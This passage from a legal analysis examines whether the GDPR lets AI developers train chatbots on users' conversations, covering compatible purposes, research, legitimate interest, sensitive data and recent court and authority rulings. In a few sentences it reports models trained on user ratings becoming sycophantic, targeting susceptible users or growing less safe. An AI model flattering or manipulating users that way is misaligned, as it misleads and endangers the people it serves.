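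The CJEU did not object in principle to the copying. Customers had provided their data for subscription contracts, and errors in the database could interfere with the service they were paying for. Correcting the errors was therefore specifically linked to performing the contracts, and customers could expect a company to do such work. The CJEU saw nothing in the case file to suggest that the data were sensitive, that the tests harmed anyone or that safeguards were missing, but it left the Hungarian court to verify this. However, it held that a company may not keep a test database for longer than the tests and corrections require, and it did not accept Digi's explanation that it had forgotten to delete the copy as a justification.

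An AI developer can similarly argue that a wrong answer is a fault in the service, and that the conversation helps locate the fault. Someone who complains presumably wants the company to fix the fault. If an internet provider may copy customer records to repair a database, an AI company should be able to copy complaints to repair a model.

### The five factors

The strength of this argument depends on the factors in Article 6(4). The list is open-ended, and no single factor is decisive. The CJEU reads the factors as requiring a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the purposes and as protecting people's legitimate expectations. They are also meant to leave the controller some flexibility.

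The link between the purposes is fairly close when a developer uses complaints about wrong answers to correct wrong answers, but it is looser than in Digi's case. Digi was repairing the system that served the customers whose records it had copied. Training produces a new model for everyone, and some of the people who complained will have stopped using the chatbot before its release. It is also harder to say what counts as a repair, because almost any change to a chatbot's behaviour can pass as an improvement, whereas Digi's customers had a contract for a defined service. CNIL treats developing an AI system and deploying it as separate operations that each need their own legal analysis, even when their purposes are directly related.

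The context includes the relationship between the company and the person, and what the person could reasonably expect. A programmer who presses thumbs-down can expect the company to use the rating, though perhaps not to keep the whole conversation. Someone who confides in a chatbot about an illness has reason to expect more discretion. The 2013 guidance mentions diaries and email services as products that may create such expectations, and a chatbot can resemble both. A notice helps, but the EDPB warns that it is not enough to show that people could reasonably expect a particular use. Expectations will change as more people learn that companies train on chats, but for old logs, the relevant expectations are those people had at the time.

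Most chat logs differ from Digi's records in the nature of the data. As far as the CJEU could tell, Digi's database held nothing sensitive, whereas chatbot users write about their health, beliefs and relationships, often in the middle of an ordinary request. The more sensitive the data, the less room there is for a new use. The developer may not know which logs contain sensitive data until it has searched them.

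The consequences for any one person are usually small, which favours compatibility. A single conversation changes the model's parameters very slightly, and the developer does not use it to make a decision about the person who wrote it. But contractors may read it, the model may repeat part of it, and the training copy may leak, as Digi's test database did. Under the authorities' 2013 guidance, distress at losing control over personal information also counts. Training is also hard to reverse. Digi could delete its copy, but the EDPB notes that, with current techniques, developers cannot easily remove personal data from a trained model.

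A model trained on people's reactions may also learn to flatter the people who rated it, or to encourage them in something harmful, as happened with simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiment. Repairing a database cannot have this effect. Article 6(4) refers to the "possible consequences" for the people concerned, which seems broad enough to include such effects.

Safeguards can make up for some weakness on the other factors. Article 6(4) mentions encryption and pseudonymisation, which replaces identifying details with codes. Developers can do both, and can filter out names and account numbers, although a detailed story may still identify someone. Setting a time limit is harder. Digi had to delete the data once its tests ended, but a chatbot company always has another model to train, so it has to set its own deadline, for example by deleting each batch of logs after releasing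 the model it was meant to improve. Anthropic, which keeps rated conversations for up to five years, would need to explain why training still requires them in the fifth year.

On these factors, a developer has a reasonable case for using old complaints to correct identified faults, provided the conversations are ordinary and the developer removes names and sets a date for deletion. The case for putting every old log into general training is much weaker, because that use corrects no specific fault, has no natural end, and includes the most private conversations.

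### Can alignment work count as research?

Reuse for scientific research is easier to justify. Under Article 5(1)(b), it shall "not be considered to be incompatible with the initial purposes", as long as the controller provides appropriate safeguards. This presumption replaces the compatibility test. It is attractive to AI companies because alignment is an active research field and, under the GDPR's preamble, "scientific research" should be read broadly to include technological development and privately funded work.

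The EDPB sets limits on that reading. Its draft guidelines were open for consultation until 25 June 2026, according to Matheson's *EDPB publishes Draft Guidelines on processing of personal data for scientific research*. They give six signs of genuine research:

- a methodical and systematic approach
- adherence to the field's ethical standards
- verifiable results that the researchers share and others can criticise
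- qualified researchers who are free to choose their questions and publish their findings
- the aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing
- the potential to contribute new knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways

Work that meets all six is presumed to be research. If any is missing, the company has to justify calling the work research. Commercial motives do not disqualify a project, and companies may protect trade secrets when they share results.

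Two of the EDPB's examples are close to the choices an AI company faces. In one, a start-up and a university study bias in generative AI with money from a foundation. They submit the project to an ethics board and publish a peer-reviewed paper, and the project qualifies even though the start-up may use the results commercially. In the other, which does not qualify, a retailer's marketing staff analyse what its online customers buy and how often they return, in order to guide its marketing. The retailer shares nothing, and its only aim is commercial.

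Alignment work can resemble either. Meta's experiment with hearts has several of the six signs, since the researchers ran a controlled test, an internal board reviewed it, and they published results that included the fall in helpfulness. It is less clear how freely they could choose the question, or whether the main aim was public knowledge or a more popular chatbot. The case is harder to make for routine post-training, because a company that adjusts its assistant before a release and publishes neither its method nor its data gives outsiders nothing to verify. The aim may be safety, which counts towards society's wellbeing, but the work still lacks openness.

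CNIL reaches a similar result with different criteria. For privately funded research, it looks for novelty, creativity, uncertainty about the outcome, a systematic method and results that others can reproduce or transfer. In principle the company must show all five, and if it can't, CNIL would examine the case individually. Post-training has uncertain outcomes, as OpenAI's sycophantic update showed, but uncertainty alone doesn't make a product launch research.

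If a company collects conversations for a study and later wants to use them for something other than research, the EDPB requires a compatibility test at that point. A team could rely on the presumption of compatibility to study whether thumbs-up ratings make models sycophantic, but it would need the test before training the next commercial assistant on the same conversations. Research also needs a legal basis, and sensitive data still require one of the exceptions in Article 9. A company that stores logs for future research has to identify at least an area of research and explain how it intends to use the data.

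British law is more permissive. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 covers any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether or not it is commercial, and treats reuse for such research as compatible if the controller meets the required safeguards. A company in the UK would not have to satisfy the EDPB's six signs, but it would still have to persuade the ICO or a court that training a product can reasonably be described as scientific research, which is doubtful for routine post-training.

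### Safety and engagement

Making an assistant safer and making it more engaging are not necessarily the same purpose, even though a developer could describe both as improvements and pursue both in one training run, as Meta did.

Meta's results suggest otherwise, since the versions trained on heart reactions were slightly less safe. People who had agreed to help make the assistant safer would not have known that their conversations might also make it less safe. The compatibility factors also give different results for safety and retention. Preventing dangerous or false answers is close to what people expect of the service they are using. Getting them to return more often mainly serves the company, and few people would expect their confessions or complaints to be used for that. The aims also require different data. An error message helps to correct code, while a record of who came back the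 next day helps to increase retention.

A serious counterargument is that engagement is a measure of quality, not a separate purpose. The 2013 guidance allows an overall purpose to cover several related operations, and people tend to return to products that work. Han and colleagues used retention as a proxy for satisfaction. The argument is reasonable if the company checks the proxy against other evidence and abandons it when the two diverge. It does not fit a project like *CharacterFlywheel*, where engagement was the stated goal. A company with that goal has a commercial purpose and should say so.

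If safety and engagement are treated as separate purposes, each must have been announced or pass the compatibility test, even when a single training run mixes rewards for both. A strong case for safety does not justify training on heart reactions to increase engagement. A developer could still use old complaints to correct errors, and take engagement signals only from people who knew about that use before they started chatting.

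### The three conversations

Suppose that the three conversations are old logs, and that the developer had announced only that it would use them to answer the user.

Using Conversation A to correct coding errors would probably pass. The programmer wanted working code and reported a specific fault, so the comparison with Digi is fairly close. The developer would have to check the code for passwords and names, and would not need the swearing. Keeping the swearing to learn which replies calm angry customers before they cancel would serve a different purpose, with a much weaker link to the programmer's request.

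Training on Conversation B would probably fail the compatibility test. It has a real link to the original purpose, because the person told the assistant that its reply had hurt and might well want it to treat others more gently. But the exchange contains a diagnosis, and the person had reason to expect discretion. Deleting the diagnosis is the obvious safeguard, but it would also remove much of what makes the exchange useful. Counting how many people object to brisk replies would be easier to defend, because Article 5(1)(b) extends the research presumption to statistical purposes. If the developer had announced the training in advance, the compatibility test would not apply, but the training would still need to satisfy Article 9. Using the exchange to learn which tone brings distressed people back the next evening would be very hard to reconcile with a request for help.

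In conversation C, the developer has to consider both the user and the friend. The user spoke aloud so that the assistant could understand the words and help with a reply. Labelling the user's sobs as distress to train the model would serve another purpose. The friend has an even stronger case against training on her message. One factor under Article 6(4) is the relationship between the controller and the people whose data it uses, and the friend has no relationship with the developer. She wrote to someone she trusted about her marriage, and the user's thumbs-up does not change how she could expect her message to be used.

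Announcing the training in advance would do little for the friend, because only the user would see the announcement. Under the GDPR, controllers don't have to inform people individually if doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but they must then at least publish the information. The EDPB warns companies not to rely routinely on this exception outside research, archiving and statistics. Even where it applies, a notice on a website that the friend has no reason to visit is weak evidence that she expected the use. The developer could remove her messages from the training copy, but the model would then be trained on advice without the conversation it was about.

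## Legitimate interest: training without asking

A company needs a legal basis for training on users' chats, even if it announces the training before the first chat. Legitimate interest is the most convenient basis because the company does not have to ask users for consent. OpenAI uses it, and most other AI developers will too, according to CNIL's *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (2026). To rely on it, a company has to pass a three-step assessment and let people object to the training.

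The company first identifies a legitimate interest, then checks that it needs the personal data to pursue that interest, and then weighs the interest against the effects on people. If it fails any step, it cannot use legitimate interest as its legal basis. It should complete the assessment before training starts and keep a record of it. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) applies these steps to AI models. The EDPB wrote it for national authorities at the request of the Irish authority, which supervises many of the large technology companies.

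### Naming the interest

The interest has to be lawful, clearly described, and real rather than speculative. It is broader than a purpose. CNIL defines the purpose as the specific reason for using the data, and the interest as the benefit the company hopes to gain.

Most AI developers will pass this step of the test, which requires a legitimate interest. The EDPB's examples of legitimate interests include developing a chatbot to assist users, and CNIL's include improving a product's performance. A commercial interest can also be legitimate, as the CJEU confirmed in 2024 in a case about a Dutch tennis association that had passed its members' details to sponsors for payment.

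A vague description of the interest makes it harder to weigh later. CNIL considers an interest like "providing new services to its users" less likely to prevail, so a specific one, such as giving fewer wrong answers to programming questions, would be much better. A company that trains on users' reactions to keep them chatting for longer also has a real and usually lawful interest. But other laws can rule an interest out. The EDPB mentions the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, which bans certain manipulative practices.

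### Would a less intrusive signal do?

Necessity is a harder test, at least if an authority applies it strictly. Training on the data must serve the interest, and there must be no less intrusive way to do so. The EDPB quotes an advocate general, one of the CJEU's legal advisers, who wrote that it is not enough for the processing to be useful to the controller.

The outcome depends largely on how well a less intrusive alternative has to work. The EDPB asks whether it would achieve the aim "just as effectively", a phrase the CJEU used in a 2023 case involving Meta. But in a footnote the EDPB also quotes an advocate general who, in a 2008 case about a German register of foreign residents, thought an alternative only had to "perform adequately", even if the more intrusive method worked better. The CJEU did not adopt his wording, and asked instead whether the central register helped officials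 apply the law more effectively.

Suppose that training on users' complaints makes a model slightly more accurate than training on paid annotators' judgments. If an alternative only has to be adequate, the judgments are probably good enough, and the company may not use the complaints. If it has to be equally effective, the company can argue that the judgments are less effective. The CJEU's wording, which requires equal effectiveness, is the better guide to what a court would do, but the company still has to make the comparison. If the judgments work just as well, the company cannot rely on legitimate interest, however useful the complaints are.

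The result of such a comparison is hard to predict. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, ratings by GPT-4 worked about as well as users' dissatisfaction, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that complaints pointed to faults that models had trouble finding themselves. A company that relies on the second finding has a stronger case for using complaints that describe a fault than for using expressions of anger that don't.

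The company should also make the comparison for each kind of data in the log. For example, a transcript usually shows which of two replies someone preferred, so the company doesn't need the recording. The EDPB also wants authorities to check that the amount of personal data is proportionate, so a company that trains on every conversation it holds should be able to explain why a sample would not be enough.

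Asking users for permission could be the less intrusive alternative. In the tennis case, the CJEU pointed out that the association could have told its members about the disclosure beforehand and asked whether they agreed. The EDPB cites this passage when it discusses data that a company collects directly from its users, though it notes that the case concerned disclosure to third parties. CNIL accepts legitimate interest partly because consent is often difficult to obtain on a large scale or when developers collect data indirectly. A chatbot company operates on a large scale, but it deals directly with every user and could ask them on screen.

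This argument can't apply in every case. If asking were always a less intrusive alternative, no company could rely on legitimate interest, yet the GDPR does not rank consent above the other legal bases. The company can also argue that too few people would agree, or that those who did would be unrepresentative. That may be true, but the company could check by asking some of its users.

### What would users expect?

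The last step is to weigh the interest against the effects on people. Benefits to users and society may count in its favor. In an example from CNIL, a company's commercial interest in building a system to detect property fraud gains weight because the public also wants less fraud. By the same reasoning, training an assistant not to give dangerous advice should count for more than training it to be popular.

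The company must weigh its own interest against people's privacy and their interest in controlling their data. The EDPB looks at how private the data are, how many people and how much data the training involves, whether any of those people are vulnerable, and how the training could affect them. Financial and location data can weigh heavily even though they are not among the GDPR's special categories. Many of these facts also matter in the compatibility test, but the company must do this weighing even if it announced the training from the start.

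Much of the weighing depends on what people could reasonably expect when they provided the data. As in the compatibility test, a notice helps the company's case but is not decisive. The EDPB also suggests considering whether the data will change the service only for that user or for every customer. Someone who corrects a chatbot sees the effect in the next reply and may well assume that the correction has no other effect.

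In the 2023 case, the CJEU considered whether Meta could use "product improvement" to justify combining what people did on Facebook with what they did on other websites and apps. The court did not rule this out as a legitimate interest, but it doubted that it could outweigh users' interests, given the scale of the processing, its impact, and that users could not reasonably expect it. Training on a chatbot's own logs is less surprising than tracking people across the internet, but the logs may be more intimate, and people do not always realise how much they have revealed.

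In one of CNIL's examples, which is close to an emotional conversation with an assistant, an online coaching service wants to train a chatbot on exchanges between clients and the people they talk to. CNIL concludes that the service needs the clients' consent because it thinks they expect confidentiality, partly because they may share sensitive information. It also finds that people in a private online meeting cannot reasonably expect the provider to use what they say to improve a model that summarises meetings. By contrast, a shop may be able to reuse footage from self-checkout cameras to improve the system that detects customers' mistakes, if it limits the risk of identifying them, tells them how the system works and lets them object easily.

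An AI company could reply that its users, unlike the coaching clients, know they are talking to an AI system. CNIL accepts that the nature of the service is relevant, and a programmer may well expect the company to learn from a coding assistant's failures. The reply is less convincing for someone who confides in an assistant about an illness or a divorce, because people can know they are talking to an AI system without knowing that the company will train a later model on what they say.

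If the balance goes against the company, it can add safeguards and weigh again. These only count if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires, so a company gets no credit for deleting data it never needed. The EDPB's suggestions include:

- replacing names and email addresses with invented ones
- waiting for a period between collecting the data and training on them
- deleting data on request, even when the law does not require it
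- letting people report cases in which the model repeats their personal data

It also encourages companies to publish the balancing test. Invented names work well when the names do not matter to the lesson, as in most code.

### The right to object

When a company relies on legitimate interest to use someone's data, that person can object under Article 21 of the GDPR on grounds relating to their particular situation. The company must then stop unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims.

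This procedure suits chatbots badly because a person who wants to keep a painful conversation out of training would have to explain why, and so tell the company more about it. The EDPB and CNIL therefore suggest an unconditional opt-out, which people can use before training starts and without giving a reason. They present it as an additional safeguard, not a general duty. But if a company passes the balancing test only because it offers such an opt-out, it cannot later make the opt-out conditional without losing its legal basis.

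CNIL recommends a simple, easy-to-find checkbox for objecting, and it insists that objecting must not affect a person's use of the service. A company that removed chat history from everyone who refused training would not meet this standard.

Developers cannot easily remove a conversation's influence from a trained model, so an objection is most effective before training, when the company can still leave the conversation out. After training, the company can delete the log and exclude it from the next model, which is one reason CNIL suggests periodic retraining. A waiting period helps only if it is long enough for people to act. When the cycle is as short as Cursor's, users need the choice before they start typing.

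People whom users mention in their chats also have the right to object. They rarely know that a company has their data, so most of them will never object.

### How the basis has fared

In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to grant an injunction to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. A consumer association from North Rhine-Westphalia had requested it. The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and that no less intrusive method would be equally effective, since Meta could not fully anonymise the large amount of data it needed.

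In the balancing test, the court gave weight to the fact that the posts were public and search engines could find them. Meta had told users about its plans, and they could object or make their posts private. The data were not supposed to include identifiers such as users' names and email addresses. The court ruled in urgent proceedings, after a summary examination, so another court could decide differently after a full trial.

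Some of the ruling's reasoning also supports a company that trains on private chats. Its interest is similar, its data is just as hard to anonymise, and it can offer an opt-out. But people who write to a chatbot have not published anything. A Facebook user who disliked Meta's plans could keep a post out of training by making it private, but a chatbot user doesn't have that option because chats are already private. The ruling therefore offers little support for the weakest part of the company's case, which concerns what people expect to happen to their words.

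Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. Even before the annulment, the decision was weak evidence against legitimate interest, because OpenAI's failure to identify a basis in time didn't show that legitimate interest would have been invalid. Belgium's authority has accepted legitimate interest for ordinary chatbot conversations.

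Ireland's Data Protection Commission has taken a stricter position on private messages. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, concerns assistants that users connect to their email or messaging accounts. Several companies had planned to train models on data that these assistants extracted from private messages, but committed not to after talks with the commission. The commission called such training a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users, and said that it "is not compliant with the GDPR".

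It paid particular attention to the people at the other end of the correspondence, who probably do not know that an AI agent can read their messages. It also warned the companies not to train on special categories of data, such as health data, unless they fully comply with the GDPR.

This is a statement of the authority's position, not a formal decision against a company. It names no companies, contains no detailed legal analysis, and leaves open whether a conversation with the assistant itself counts as a private communication. The Data Protection Commission reminds people of their right to opt out of training, which suggests that it does not regard all training on users' data as unlawful. Still, a message is just as private after a user pastes it into a chat window, and its author is just as unlikely to know it was shared. A company that promises not to train on a connected inbox, but trains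 on messages pasted from it, would need to explain the difference.

### The proposed change to the GDPR

The EU may soon write this use of legitimate interest into the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. A new Article 88c would recognise developing and operating AI as a potential legitimate interest. Companies would still have to pass the necessity and balancing tests, and would have to offer an unconditional right to object, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*.

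The proposal then went to the member states' governments in the Council of the EU. They opposed the article in April 2026, as Agence Europe (2026) reported, although the EDPB and the authority that supervises the EU's own institutions had been prepared to support it with added safeguards. Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* that by late May a new draft again suggested AI systems could rely on legitimate interest. Denmark was still dissatisfied, complaining in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that without Article 88c it was hard to see any real simplification for AI.

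The negotiating position the Council adopted on 21 October restores the article as Article 88bis. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes its main rules. Companies may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. Safeguards and the Article 21 right to object apply to all processing of personal data for AI, whatever its legal basis. A narrow exception covers sensitive data that remain in a training set by accident. A company may not collect such data deliberately and must delete any it finds. If deletion is technically impossible, it must keep the data out of the model's output and away from third parties.

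That exception fits scraped web pages better than chat logs. A company that collects millions of personal conversations knows that many of them will mention illness, sex or religion, so it would struggle to argue that it collected this information by accident.

The Council also rejected the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data, but under its new Article 25a, pseudonymised data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind them. A developer that buys coded chat logs from another company might then fall outside the GDPR, as long as it really could not work out who wrote them. Companies would have to report a data breach to the authorities only if it was likely to create a high risk for people, and they could more easily refuse excessive requests from people who want to see their own data.

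Supporters want legal certainty and a more competitive European industry. Companies already use legitimate interest for training, but cannot be sure that every authority and court will accept it. The Irish minister Thomas Byrne, whose government led the Council's negotiations, expects the package to reduce compliance costs and encourage innovation, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Aura Salla, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators, argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data.

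The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calls the change a "digital expropriation". According to noyb's *AI* (2026), the article would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful, including the use of decades-old chats and data about people who have never used an AI product. The group expects large American companies to benefit most, because few European ones have as much data or capital. It also dismisses the Council's safeguards, arguing that the rules they refer to would apply anyway.

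For most chatbot training, noyb is correct about the right to object, because Article 21 already lets people object to processing based on legitimate interest. The Council's version would add to that right only where a company relied on another basis, such as a contract with the user. The Council's version is also weaker than the unconditional right the Commission had proposed.

The claim that training would become automatically lawful is more doubtful. Cornelißen reads the text as keeping the balancing test, because the legal basis the new article refers to includes that test. On this reading, the article would change little, since the EDPB already accepts that developing a chatbot can be a legitimate interest. The article would matter a great deal if courts took it as a sign that AI companies should normally win the balancing test, as noyb fears. The Council could remove much of this uncertainty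 by stating in the article that companies must still prove necessity and carry out the balancing test in each case.

*EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) reports that Spain wanted to keep requiring companies to justify their use of real data, while Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to a special rule for one technology. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Germany had pressed for further loosening of the GDPR, and noyb counts it among the supporters of the AI article, so its vote should not be read as opposition to AI training.

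None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can it begin negotiating with the Council and the Commission. Its negotiators have more than 1,500 amendments to consider, and they disagree with each other. Salla wants deregulation, while Marina Kaljurand told a consumer organisation's event that she would not compromise on data protection. Until the institutions agree, companies have to meet the three-step test in the current GDPR.

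### Conversations A and C

Suppose the company told users, next to the text box, that it trains on chats to correct wrong answers and that it offers an unconditional opt-out.

In conversation A, the company can name a specific interest, which is giving programmers code that works. An authority could ask whether invented exercises with automatic tests would train the model just as well, and the company would need evidence that real failures improve the training. If it has that evidence and removes the swearing, passwords and names, it should pass the balancing test, because the rest of the log reveals little about the programmer's private life.

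The result could change if the company used the log to keep frustrated customers from cancelling, because that mostly benefits the company and the notice gave the programmer no reason to expect it.

The company has to justify using each kind of data in Conversation C. The recording of the user crying fails the necessity test, because the sound of crying would not help the model learn which answers are wrong. A company that wanted to train its assistant to recognise distress would have a better reason to use it, but could record volunteers instead. Few people who cry during a private conversation would expect a company to keep the recording for training.

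Training on the friend's messages is harder to justify than training on anything the user said, for the same reasons that counted against it in the compatibility test. The Data Protection Commission's concern about people who do not know that an AI system has their messages applies fully to her, although its statement does not directly cover her messages, because the user read them aloud and the assistant did not take them from a connected account. She is in a similar position to the people in CNIL's example of a private online meeting, except that they at least chose to use the service. A company could probably train an assistant to give good advice about friendships using invented conversations, or conversations from volunteers who write only about themselves.

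Legitimate interest should therefore not cover training on the friend's messages. The company could still count the thumbs-up as one satisfied user without keeping the conversation. The opt-out would protect the friend only if the user happened to have switched training off.

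## When a feeling counts as sensitive data

Legitimate interest may allow training on the error message in conversation A but not on the diagnosis in conversation B, because health data fall under Article 9 of the GDPR. Explicit consent is the realistic exception under Article 9(2) for training on chats. Article 9 also covers data about racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone.

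Article 9 of the GDPR does not list emotion as sensitive data, so it does not protect a message like "this sucks" just because it shows anger. But people who express strong feelings often give a reason, which may be an illness, a relationship or a belief. The CJEU's rulings support an argument that Article 9 protects many emotional reactions. Under those rulings, data count as sensitive even if they reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly, and whether or not the company wanted them. If a company cannot separate sensitive data from the rest, Article 9 protects the whole set. If all of this holds for chat logs, a company that trains on unsorted logs needs explicit consent for every conversation in them.

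### Feelings that reveal something else

The CJEU set the rule on indirect data in a 2022 Lithuanian case, C-184/20. Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online, including the name of a spouse or partner. The declarations did not mention sexual orientation, but readers could work it out from the partner's name. The CJEU held that publishing the name therefore counted as processing sensitive data.

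Pesch (2025) notes that the CJEU has expressly brought such proxy data within Article 9. This matters for machine learning, Pesch explains, because data that only indirectly indicate a sensitive trait can still produce a strongly biased model. Pesch's example is COMPAS, software that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. A chatbot could use such data similarly, as Williams and colleagues showed in an experiment where their model learned to pick out susceptible users.

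Under the GDPR, health data include anything that reveals the state of a person's physical or mental health. "I've cried every day since the doctor called" probably does, but "I'm stressed about this deadline" does not, because stress before a deadline is not an illness. A remark like the one in conversation B, that a reply is the first thing to comfort someone in days, is harder to classify because, on its own, it could come from a person with depression or from one whose dog has died.

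Under CJEU case law, data can count as sensitive even when it is uncertain what the data reveals about a person. In C-21/23, a 2024 case about medicines sold online, the court treated customers' orders as health data even though some customers might have been buying for someone else. It was enough that the medicine was probably for the person who ordered it. After that ruling, a developer would find it difficult to argue that a message isn't sensitive merely because it has another possible explanation.

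There has to be some limit, because a model might find statistical signs of depression in someone's word choice or the time they write, and if every such correlation counted, all text would be health data. A sensible test would be whether an ordinary reader of the conversation could draw the conclusion with reasonable confidence. Subtler signs would become sensitive once somebody used them. If a company runs software over its logs and stores the label "probably depressed", that label is health data, even if it is wrong. The CJEU has not drawn the line in this way, but it has held that Article 9 applies whether or not the revealed information is correct.

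### One diagnosis in a large log

In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023), the CJEU held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set as soon as it contains one sensitive item. The case concerned Meta's tracking of its users on other websites and apps, which could include dating services and health sites.

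For chat logs, the result depends on what "separate" means. The company doesn't know what is in a message when it arrives, and people mention illness in the middle of requests about recipes or spreadsheets. On a strict reading, the company has therefore collected everything together, and a single diagnosis brings the whole log under Article 9. On a looser reading, the ban covers only the conversations that contain something sensitive, because the company stores conversations as distinct records and could sort them before any reach the training set.

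The strict reading suits Meta's tracking better than it suits training. Meta was combining the data about each person into a single profile, so a visit to a clinic's website affected how the company could use the rest of that person's data. In a training set, one user's diagnosis reveals nothing about the programmer in the next record. The strict reading does make sense within a single conversation, because the diagnosis in conversation B is part of what the model learns from.

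### The case against Snap

In September 2026, German judges applied both rules to My AI, a chatbot based on ChatGPT inside the messaging app Snapchat, which is open to users from the age of 13. Before their first chat, users had to confirm a pop-up in which Snap explained that My AI could use the information they gave to improve Snap Inc.'s products and to personalise their experience, including advertisements. Snap also told them that their feedback helped to improve My AI.

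The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv, sent Snap a warning letter in October 2023 and sued in March 2024, according to *Snap faces up to 250,000 euros per breach over My AI chats* (Rijo, 2026). It won on every point in the Cologne regional court's judgment, *33 O 120/24* (Landgericht Köln, 2026). The court ordered Snap to stop using personal data from My AI for advertising in the way the pop-up described without a legal basis. It also banned pre-ticked consent boxes for advertising and the preselection of alcohol and gambling as advertising topics in minors' accounts. Each breach can cost the company up to €250,000, or the court can order up to six months' detention for its board members.

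The defendant was Snap Group Limited, the London company that contracts with German users. It argued that only its American parent collected the data. The court held Snap Group at least jointly responsible because its terms of service gave it extensive rights over users' content and provided for personalised advertising (Pfitzer, 2026, *Sensible Daten im KI-Chatbot*).

Snap also denied that it processed sensitive data. It called the advertisements merely contextual and pointed out that it advised users not to share sensitive information. If users shared it anyway, Snap argued, they were forcing the data on the company, and Article 9 did not apply to such "imposed collection".

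The court found no support for this defence in the wording of Article 9 or in the CJEU's case law, according to de lege data's *LG Köln zu KI-Chatbot* (2026), an analysis on a German data protection blog. In the Meta case, the CJEU had already held that the ban applies whether or not the company is trying to obtain sensitive information. The Cologne judges added that by complaining that data was imposed on it, Snap had indirectly admitted to processing sensitive data. Snap had also told the court that it used the text of people's requests to decide whether to show an advertisement in My AI, and which one.

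Snap's claim that the data were unwanted also fitted badly with the product's design. My AI greeted new users with the line "You can ask me all sorts of questions…", which the court saw as encouragement to share personal information with it. Snap's advice against sharing sensitive details was on a subpage of its privacy pages. Föhlisch, in *LG Köln*, quotes the court's view that this was a non-binding recommendation that most users would never see. The judges also thought that users as young as 13 were more likely than adults to share such details because they are less aware of the risks. Ramona Pop, who heads vzbv, said that the chatbot presents itself as a friend and that the resulting relationship tempts people to reveal sensitive information.

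The court was right to reject the defence. Someone who volunteers details of an illness to get advice has not agreed to any other use of them. If volunteering were enough, Article 9 would protect people only from companies that asked direct questions, and not from a chatbot that got people to reveal the same details without asking.

Because Article 9 applied, Snap could not rely on legitimate interest. It had not claimed to have explicit consent, and the court saw no other exception. The court found that Snap would have lost even if Article 9 had not applied. Pressing "Okay" on the pop-up was not consent, and legitimate interest failed because Snap had not told users, when it collected their data, which interest it was pursuing. The court also doubted that the balancing test would have favored Snap, given how young many of its users are.

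The judgment concerns advertising. The pop-up also mentioned improving products, which could include training, but vzbv did not ask the court to rule on that. The court's reasoning about Article 9 should also apply to training, because the ban does not depend on what the company does with the data. Its reasoning about the facts may not apply to a product such as a coding assistant for adults, which does not encourage users to confide in it. A court would need other evidence that users give it sensitive data. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Snapchat darf KI-Chatdaten nicht einfach für Werbung nutzen* (2026) reports that the ruling is not final and that Snap plans to challenge it.

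A higher court in the same city had been more lenient in May 2025, when it allowed Meta to train on public posts. It accepted that users had made the sensitive details in their own public posts manifestly public, which is one of the exceptions in Article 9(2). For people mentioned in other users' posts, it held that the ban takes effect only after the person concerned makes a request. It took this idea from C-136/17, a 2019 CJEU ruling that requires search engines to comply with the ban within their powers and capabilities, in practice by checking pages when someone complains.

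Neither argument helps an AI company much with private chats, because nobody has made them public. A search engine indexes pages that other people have published, while a chatbot company receives messages directly from its users and can ask for their consent. The comparison with a search engine is more plausible for people like the friend in conversation C, because the company has no contact with them, though she would probably never learn that she had a reason to complain.

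### The Belgian decision on training

On 17 November 2026, Belgium's data protection authority, the Autorité de protection des données, announced a ruling on chatbot training in *L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*. Users of an app for creating personalised chatbots had complained that the company trained and ran its chatbots on their personal data without a valid legal basis. The authority did not name the company.

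The authority divided the conversations into "normal" and sensitive ones. For normal conversations, it accepted legitimate interest as the legal basis for training. It considered the training necessary to make the chatbots' replies more coherent and relevant, and found that users could reasonably expect it and that the company had several safeguards in place. This is a more generous view of users' expectations than CNIL took in the case of the coaching service, although people may confide in a personalised chatbot much as they would in a coach.

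The company needed explicit consent to use sensitive conversations and did not have it. The authority also found that the company had not told users clearly enough how it used either kind of conversation. The company corrected its privacy policy for normal data while the case was still open. It received a reprimand and has four months to fix its training on sensitive data and what it tells users about that training. After that, it must pay €1,000 a day for each of these two failings it has not fixed. The parties had 30 days to appeal.

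The authority's announcement does not explain how a company should tell the two kinds of conversation apart. It defines sensitive data broadly, including data from which someone could infer a person's health, sexual orientation or religious beliefs. That definition follows the CJEU, but it makes sorting conversations harder. A search for the word "depression" would find conversation B, but it would miss one in which a person writes that they have stopped answering the door.

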